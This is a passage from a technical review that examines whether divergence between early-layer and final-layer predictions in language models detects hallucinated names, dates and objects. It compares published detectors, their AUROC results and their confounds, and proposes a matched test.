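The clearest evidence that late change accompanies errors comes from vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. In *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) tested three such models with 7 billion parameters each: InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. They used captions for pictures whose objects annotators had recorded, so they could separate words for objects in the picture from words for objects the model had made up.

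For each of these words, they took the top-ranked tokens at the final layer, for example the top 40, and added up their probabilities at each earlier layer. In all three models, this total was higher for real objects than for invented ones at around layers 20 to 30. The pattern held for lists of 20 to 80 tokens.

The total probability an early layer gives to the final layer's top tokens sets a minimum for the JSD between the two layers, so a low total implies high divergence. Suppose the final layer gives its top 40 tokens a combined probability of 0.95. If an early layer gives the same tokens 0.6, the JSD must be at least 0.10 nats. If it gives them only 0.2, the JSD must be at least 0.33 nats.

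The comparison is also fairer than one between names and function words, because both groups are words for objects. But Fazli and colleagues read the layers with the plain readout, which made errors seem to arise late in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. An invented object is also a different kind of mistake from an invented date, because the picture contains the evidence against the object, while a date has to come from what the model learned in training.

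In SAKED, which also deals with image captions, Li, Kong and colleagues instead compare neighbouring layers. They apply the plain readout at every layer and compute the JSD between each layer's prediction and the previous layer's. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 writes a caption that mentions "people" who aren't in the picture, and at that word the JSD rises sharply at around layer 28. They report that output tends to be more faithful when the transitions between layers 24 and 27 are stable.

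The evidence for this is thin. The published plot follows a single invented word, and the paper reports no sample size or correlation for the link between stable layers and faithful output. Without the same curve for a correct word such as "bus", we can't tell whether the jump at layer 28 signals an error or happens at most nouns in this model.

The decoding method doesn't settle the matter either. It combines the JSD with two measures of how steadily the model attends to parts of the picture, then contrasts the layer with the best combined score against the one with the worst, so any gain could come from the attention measures rather than the JSD.

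### Reversals of direction

In their layer-skipping study, Li, You and colleagues measure the direction in which predictions change between layers instead of the size of the change. They subtract each layer's predicted probabilities from the next layer's, then take the cosine similarity between consecutive differences. A value near 1 means the prediction keeps moving in the same direction, and a value near −1 means it reverses. They call this similarity the driftance value and treat a clearly negative one as a sign of hallucination.

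To test this, they removed the deeper layers of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B one at a time and measured accuracy on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Removing layers with negative driftance tended to raise accuracy, except for the final layer, whose output the head is trained to decode. The comparison has one point per layer, averaged over a whole benchmark, so it doesn't show whether reversals were more common at the tokens the model got wrong.

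The decoding method DeLask blends a layer's hidden state with the previous layer's whenever driftance falls below a threshold. On Llama-3-8B, it raised all nine benchmark scores by 0.2 to 2.0 points, while DoLa lowered all nine. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, where MC1 rose from 39.7 to 41.7. With 817 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.7 points, and the threshold was the best of five tried on the same benchmark.

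The size of the reversal also makes almost no difference to the method. The formula is meant to rely more on the previous layer when driftance is closer to −1, but at the best setting the weight on the current layer stays between 49.7% and 50%. DeLask therefore roughly averages the two hidden states whenever it detects a reversal.

SAKED and DeLask both measure change from one layer to the next rather than the distance between an early layer and the final one. Suppose that, over three successive layers, the probabilities of Seattle, Olympia and everything else go from 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and then to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The second update points in almost the opposite direction to the first, with a driftance of −0.98. Yet the first and last predictions are close, with a JSD of only 0.014 nats.

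Small steps can also add up to a large change. If the probability of Seattle falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in eight equal steps while that of Olympia rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the direction never changes and no two neighbouring predictions are more than 0.010 nats apart. But the first and last are 0.37 nats apart, more than half the maximum. DoLa's measure would register a large change, while SAKED's and DeLask's would classify every step as stable.

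## How well does the divergence detect wrong answers?

Few studies have tested layer divergence directly as an error detector. In the most direct test, a neural network trained on the JSD at every layer reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89. That is far better than chance, but entropy did about as well or better. The result also doesn't show that a large divergence means a wrong answer.

### A classifier trained on the JSD

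The test comes from Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, who used the JSD as a rival for their own detector. For each answer, they computed the JSD between the final-layer prediction and the prediction at every earlier layer, with the usual rescaling before the output head. In a model with 32 layers, that gives 32 numbers. (They don't name the model in this comparison, but nearly all the scores match those they report elsewhere for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.)

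They then trained two classifiers, a linear probe (which computes a weighted sum) and a small neural network, to separate right answers from wrong ones using only these numbers. Each of the four question-answering datasets supplied about 10,000 examples, half of them right, and a fifth of the examples were used for testing.

TriLens itself uses the entropy of single predictions, which it reads from three places in each layer: the attention output, the feedforward output, and the hidden state. Yang and colleagues also report scores for the hidden state's entropy alone, which is the fairer comparison for the JSD because both have one number per layer.

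These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Signal | HaluEval | SQuAD2 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.709 |
| Output entropy, averaged over the answer | 0.657 | 0.625 | 0.666 | 0.593 |
| Hidden-state entropy at the best single layer | 0.727 | 0.754 | 0.864 | 0.834 |
| JSD at every layer, linear probe | 0.679 | 0.719 | 0.811 | 0.838 |
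| Hidden-state entropy at every layer, linear probe | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.872 | 0.839 |
| JSD at every layer, neural network | 0.762 | 0.854 | 0.893 | 0.868 |
| Hidden-state entropy at every layer, neural network | 0.871 | 0.898 | 0.912 | 0.854 |
| Full TriLens, neural network | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.886 |

The JSD clearly carries some information about whether an answer is right. With the neural network, it beat perplexity by 0.16 to 0.23. But perplexity is a single number that needs no training, while the classifiers were trained on about 8,000 labeled examples.

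Classifiers trained the same way on entropy beat those trained on the JSD on the three datasets that come with supporting text. On TriviaQA, where the model has to rely on memory, the two linear probes tied and the neural network did slightly better with the JSD. This is the JSD's most encouraging result, since TriviaQA is also the closest of the four datasets to the problem of invented names and dates. Only the full TriLens, which uses three times as many numbers, outperforms the JSD on every dataset, although Yang and colleagues write that entropy does.

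Still, the JSD seems to add little information beyond entropy. When Yang and colleagues gave the neural network both the JSD values and the TriLens entropies, the AUROC rose by less than 0.001 on average. On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the best single layer for entropy was the last one, so the scores of 0.864 and 0.834 come from the model's ordinary prediction, without any early layers. The linear probe with 32 JSD values scored 0.811 and 0.838.

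### What the classifier may have learned

A trained classifier can learn that a high JSD predicts a wrong answer at one layer and a correct answer at another. If wrong answers tended to have a low JSD at layer 10 and a high one at layer 30, the classifier would use both patterns, and its AUROC would be high even though "more divergence means more errors" is false at layer 10. Yang and colleagues don't report the direction of the relationship at any layer, or the AUROC of the raw JSD at a single layer. Anyone who wants to use the size of the divergence as a warning without training a classifier would most need the single-layer AUROC.

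The JSD values may also be a roundabout measure of the model's confidence wherever the early predictions are nearly flat.

HaluEval had the opposite problem. According to Yang and colleagues, the middle layers had already converged on the final prediction, so the JSD was close to zero for both right and wrong answers. This may depend on which token they measured, but they say only that they applied a fixed rule to every example. Classifiers of this kind often read the last token of the answer, where the model is predicting what comes after the answer. If theirs did too, the JSD is weak evidence about the step where the model chose a name or a date.

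It is also unclear how well the results apply to errors that a model makes itself. Yang and colleagues ran the model over each finished answer, and they describe a typical error as a wrong token that the context has forced on the model. If the model would have said "Olympia", reading "Seattle" may well disrupt its predictions. A token the model fabricates itself is harder to catch because it is the one the model preferred. SQuAD2 also mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, so a detector could do well by identifying when the passage contains no answer.

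Some of the signal may come from differences in how the right and wrong examples are worded. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the best single layers for entropy on HaluEval and SQuAD2 were layers 1 and 2, with AUROCs of 0.699 and 0.749. Layers this early have hardly begun to process the question, so their entropy probably reflects wording more than factual accuracy.

### An earlier test on idioms

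Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, ran a smaller test in which the model chose the tokens itself. They gave GPT-2 XL 330 English idioms with the last word missing and recorded whether it supplied the right word. At each layer j, they measured the cross-entropy between the early prediction and the token ŷ that the model finally chose:

score at layer j = −ln Pⱼ(ŷ)

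This is the KL divergence to the early-layer prediction from a distribution that gives ŷ a probability of 1. It is therefore close to a layer divergence, except that it treats the model as certain of its final prediction.

Wrong completions had visibly higher scores than right ones, which agrees with the view that late settling is a warning sign. However, the AUROC of 0.92 that Brothers and colleagues report comes from the last layer, where no early prediction is involved. The score there is the negative log of the chosen token's final probability. It averaged 0.43 for right completions and 1.91 for wrong ones, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.15. The result shows that GPT-2 XL was less confident when it was wrong, but it does not measure how well an earlier layer would have detected wrong answers.

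Many of the idioms were also nearly impossible to complete, because the prompt contained only one common word. Brothers and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't distinguish an open-ended prompt from a gap in the model's knowledge. When GPT-2 XL wrote a short text about Alan Turing, the score rose sharply at several false dates and places, but it was also high wherever many continuations would have made sense.

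### From a token score to an answer score

Layer divergence has one value per token, but most datasets label whole answers as right or wrong. Researchers therefore need a rule for combining the token values, and their choice of rule can change which answer seems more likely to be wrong.

Suppose a model writes two answers of ten tokens each. Both contain eight function words, a name and a date. The JSD values, in nats, are invented:

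| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each function word | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Name | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Date | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mean of all ten tokens | 0.140 | 0.132 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the name and date | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The mean divergence flags the correct answer as wrong, even though the divergence at the name and date is much higher in the wrong answer. The function words differ by only 0.06, but there are eight of them, so together they outweigh the two tokens for the name and date. In a longer sentence, the name and date would affect the mean even less.

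Taking the maximum solves this problem but makes the score depend on the answer's length. If every token has a 2% chance of an unusually high value for a reason unrelated to accuracy, a ten-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a 100-token answer has an 87% chance. A detector based on the maximum would flag long answers whether or not they were true.

Scoring only names, dates and numbers avoids both problems but requires finding those tokens first. Tokens within a name also differ in how useful they are. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) compared the first token of each hallucinated span with the later ones, using scores computed from the final logits. The first token was easier to detect, and entropy was the best score for detecting it. None of the scores worked reliably at every position. The rest of a name is usually easy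 to predict, so averaging over the whole name would weaken the signal.

The best rule also depends on the signal. For a detector based on attention, described below, replacing the mean with the maximum lowered the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.795. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers based on hidden states did better when they read the end of the first sentence instead of the end of the whole answer, and attribute this to repetition and drift in the later text.

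Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's output entropy scored 0.593 on TriviaQA when averaged over the answer, while its last-layer entropy scored 0.834 under their own rule for which tokens to use and how to combine their values. Both entropies measure how uncertain the model's ordinary prediction is, so most of the gap must come from that rule. The gap is larger than most of the differences between competing methods.

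### Related signals

Several detectors measure changes inside the model without comparing an early layer with the last one. SAKED and the layer-skipping study, for instance, compare neighbouring layers. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) works on an even smaller scale, computing the JSD between the predictions just before and just after a single feedforward step.

ReDeEP is meant for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Feedforward steps are thought to supply facts from the model's memory, so a large change in the prediction at one of them (a high JSD) may mean that the model is overriding the document. ReDeEP combines the JSD with a measure of how much the model draws on the retrieved text. With retrieval, a high JSD is suspicious because the right answer should be in the document. Without a document, it could mean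 that the model has correctly recalled a fact.

ReDeEP scored 0.49 on HotpotQA with Mistral-7B in one outside test, which is no better than guessing. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) quotes this result from earlier work. The developers of a rival method ran the test, so the score may understate how well ReDeEP works.

*Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (Kim, Bibi and colleagues, 2024) tracks how much usable information the layers gain or lose as they process a prompt, with the aim of detecting unanswerable questions and ambiguous prompts. It treats a shortage of information as the warning sign, rather than a large gap between an early prediction and the final one.

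*Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) also computes a JSD at each layer, but between the model's predictions for two wordings of the same question. If the model knows the answer, its predictions should stay similar across wordings. In one example, Llama was asked in two ways where the father of the caliph Yazid III died, and it answered "Damascus" and "Damascus, Syria". When asked where the director of a Polish film had studied, it answered "University of Warsaw" to one wording and "Poland" to the other. The right answer was the National Film School in Łódź.

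When the model hallucinated, the JSD between the two wordings rose sharply at around layers 15 to 25 and stayed high. The KL divergence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones because it was high in the middle layers for both. Sui and colleagues attribute this to KL's sensitivity to tokens with tiny probabilities, which can change with the grammar of the question. That is a reasonable argument for using the JSD, but they show only plots for a few prompts and give no AUROC.

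Their threshold is also puzzling, because they flag a hallucination when the JSD exceeds 1.0 but state that the JSD lies between 0 and 1. A standard JSD could never exceed 1.0, so their code must use a different scale.

Sui and colleagues use the detector to decide when a model should consult outside documents. Removing it lowered the system's score by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and by 1.6 points on both TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Replacing it with a trained classifier gave about the same results overall. These effects are modest and can't be credited to layer divergence in DoLa's sense, because the detector compares two wordings of a prompt, not early and final layers. Sui and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same wrong answer to both wordings would pass the check.

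### Does contrasting layers make errors easier to spot?

*Decoding Uncertainty* tested how well a model's probabilities predict its errors when it decodes with DoLa or SLED. The tests covered news summaries, German-to-English translation and programming problems, as well as trivia questions.

The test ranks answers by uncertainty, removes the most uncertain ones first, and tracks the average quality of the rest. The prediction-rejection ratio compares the result with a perfect ranking, which would score 100. A negative ratio means the method tends to remove the better answers first. Unlike the AUROC, this measure doesn't require each answer to be classed as strictly right or wrong, so it also works for translations and summaries.

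The study tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a version of Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. It measured uncertainty by the probability of the whole answer and by the average entropy of its tokens, and it used several quality scores for some tasks. DoLa was worse than ordinary decoding at ranking errors in 33 of 42 comparisons. Most of the differences were small, although for Llama-3-8B's translations the ratio fell from 59.6 to 50.3 on one quality score.

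DoLa also made the models more confident. On the trivia questions, the average entropy fell from 0.13 to 0.05 in Llama-2 and from 0.80 to 0.41 in Llama-3. Greater confidence alone doesn't make wrong answers harder to detect, because a detector only has to rank them as less certain than correct ones, but DoLa didn't improve that ranking either.

SLED did worse than ordinary decoding in all ten comparisons, which covered only Llama-2, but its results on answer probability probably reflect a software problem. The study measures that probability by the negative log-likelihood, which can't be below zero because no probability is greater than 1. SLED's average on TriviaQA is −1,721, compared with 8.43 for ordinary decoding, so the code must have been treating something other than normalised probabilities as SLED's output. SLED's negative ratio on TriviaQA is therefore weak evidence about the method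 itself.

These results concern the decoder's output probabilities. The study never uses the JSD as a score, so it doesn't test whether the JSD at a token predicts an error. The results do suggest that anyone who wants a reliable warning should compute it from the model's original probabilities rather than DoLa's.

### Cheaper detectors

Layer divergence requires access to a model's hidden states and an extra application of the output head for every layer. To be worth the extra work, it should detect wrong answers better than methods that use only the output probabilities from a single run.

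One of these is the Calibrated Entropy Score, which Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. It starts from a reference collection of token entropies, taken from earlier answers. For a new answer, it finds the share of reference tokens whose entropy is no higher than the answer's mean entropy, and the same share for the answer's maximum. The score is the geometric mean of the two:

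CES = √( F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy) )

If 60% of the reference tokens fall below the answer's mean and 95% below its maximum, the score is √(0.60 × 0.95), or 0.75. Because the score combines the mean with the maximum, one very uncertain token can raise it but can't determine it alone. Villani and colleagues tried 44 ways of summarising the entropies, and this one had the best average rank.

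They tested it on ten models and eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each pair, and used GPT-4.1-nano to decide which answers were wrong. These are some of the AUROCs, with the version of the score that needs no labelled answers:

| Model | Dataset | Calibrated Entropy Score | Length-normalised entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.703 |
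| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Natural Questions | 0.568 | 0.574 | 0.544 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.685 | 0.668 | 0.525 |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.555 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.645 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.536 |

Averaged over all eight datasets, the Calibrated Entropy Score beats length-normalised entropy by only about 0.005 in each of these two models. Semantic entropy requires more computation but did worse than both in all of these rows. Villani and colleagues used the same answers to build the reference collection and to test the Calibrated Entropy Score, so it could perform slightly worse on new answers.

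Van Dijk's detector instead computes, for each attention head, the KL divergence between the head's attention weights and a uniform distribution over all positions. A head that divides its attention equally among four tokens scores 0, and one that puts 0.97 on a single token and 0.01 on each of the others scores 1.22. Van Dijk averages each head's scores over the answer and trains a linear classifier on these averages.

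On three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the detector's AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA and 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K. These figures are similar to the JSD classifier's, and the detector does not need to read out early-layer predictions.

Van Dijk also reports that the signal is strongest at names and numbers, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Names made up about 73% of the words in the top 1% by attention divergence, compared with two-thirds of all 1,445 words in the sample. The top 1% is only about 15 words, so it contained about 11 names, when chance would give about 10.

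Classifiers that use the hidden states directly can score higher. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.937 to 0.963 for a linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the layer that worked best for that model and dataset.

However, scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. Length-normalised entropy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA scores 0.727 in Villani and colleagues' tests and 0.593 in Yang and colleagues'. SAPLMA, an older classifier based on hidden states, scores above 0.90 throughout *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* but only 0.70 to 0.78 with Llama-3-8B in *TriLens*. The JSD's 0.868 on TriviaQA therefore doesn't prove that it is better than the Calibrated Entropy Score, which scored 0.719. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same answers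 with the same labels.

### Difficulty or falsehood?

The main problem with all these results is that divergence may reflect how hard or rare a fact is rather than whether the model got it right. Models make more mistakes on rare facts, so a score that measured only rarity would still appear to detect errors. But it couldn't distinguish a correct date from an invented one if both were equally obscure.

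How common the facts are could have a large effect on the AUROC. Suppose a model answers 45 of 50 questions about common facts correctly, but only 20 of 50 about rare facts. If the JSD has the same low value for every common fact and the same high value for every rare one, its AUROC is 0.77 over all 100 answers but 0.5 within either group.

Van Dijk's results suggest that something like this happens with attention. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.767 on TriviaQA using only the question's tokens, before the model had written anything, compared with 0.871 using the answer's tokens. There was no answer yet in the first case, so the detector must have been responding to the question. Such a detector doesn't detect false statements, but it is still useful for deciding when a model should look something up.

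Internal scores can also respond to properties other than accuracy, such as coherence. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several scores computed from hidden states and found that one detected incoherent answers almost perfectly. If a model's wrong answers also tend to be incoherent, such a score will appear to measure accuracy.

A test that separated these explanations would need the following steps:

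1. Let the model write its own answers, and have people mark the first token of each name, date or number as right or wrong.
2. Choose a few contrast layers before seeing any results, for example those a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up, and leave out layer 0.
3. Compute the standard JSD at each marked token, once with the plain readout (including the rescaling) and once with a tuned lens.
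4. Compare right and wrong tokens only when they are of the same type and the final layer was about equally confident in both, for example when the top token's probability was between 0.6 and 0.7.
5. Report the AUROC of the raw JSD within these matched groups, with no trained classifier.

Matching on confidence wouldn't remove every difference in rarity. Comparing right and wrong answers about the same fact, as Jiang and colleagues did, would help.

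The best layer for detection varies widely, so researchers need to fix the layers in advance. Otherwise, anyone who tries 32 layers and reports the best one will get a good score partly by luck. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* found that layers 30 and 31 worked best on maths, while layers 14 to 16 worked best on history and counting. Wang, Cao and colleagues tried several rules for choosing a layer for hidden-state classifiers, and most of them failed to find good layers consistently. Their own rule, based on how many dimensions the hidden states effectively occupy, did better.

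Whether a high score indicates an error can also depend on the layer. In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026), an attention-based score at layer 2 detected translations that had no basis in the original text, with an AUROC of 0.946. At the last layer, its AUROC for repetitive translations was 0.374, so a high score there pointed to a better translation. If the JSD behaves similarly, a single rule such as "high means false" won't work, and users will need labelled examples for each model.

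The proposed test doesn't need much data. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong tokens, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.013, so even a true value of 0.55 would be distinguishable from chance. If the matched AUROC stayed at 0.5 at all the chosen layers, the divergence would be only a compute-intensive way to measure confidence and difficulty. If it were clearly above 0.5 at the same depth in several models, the layers would provide information about truth that the final probabilities don't.
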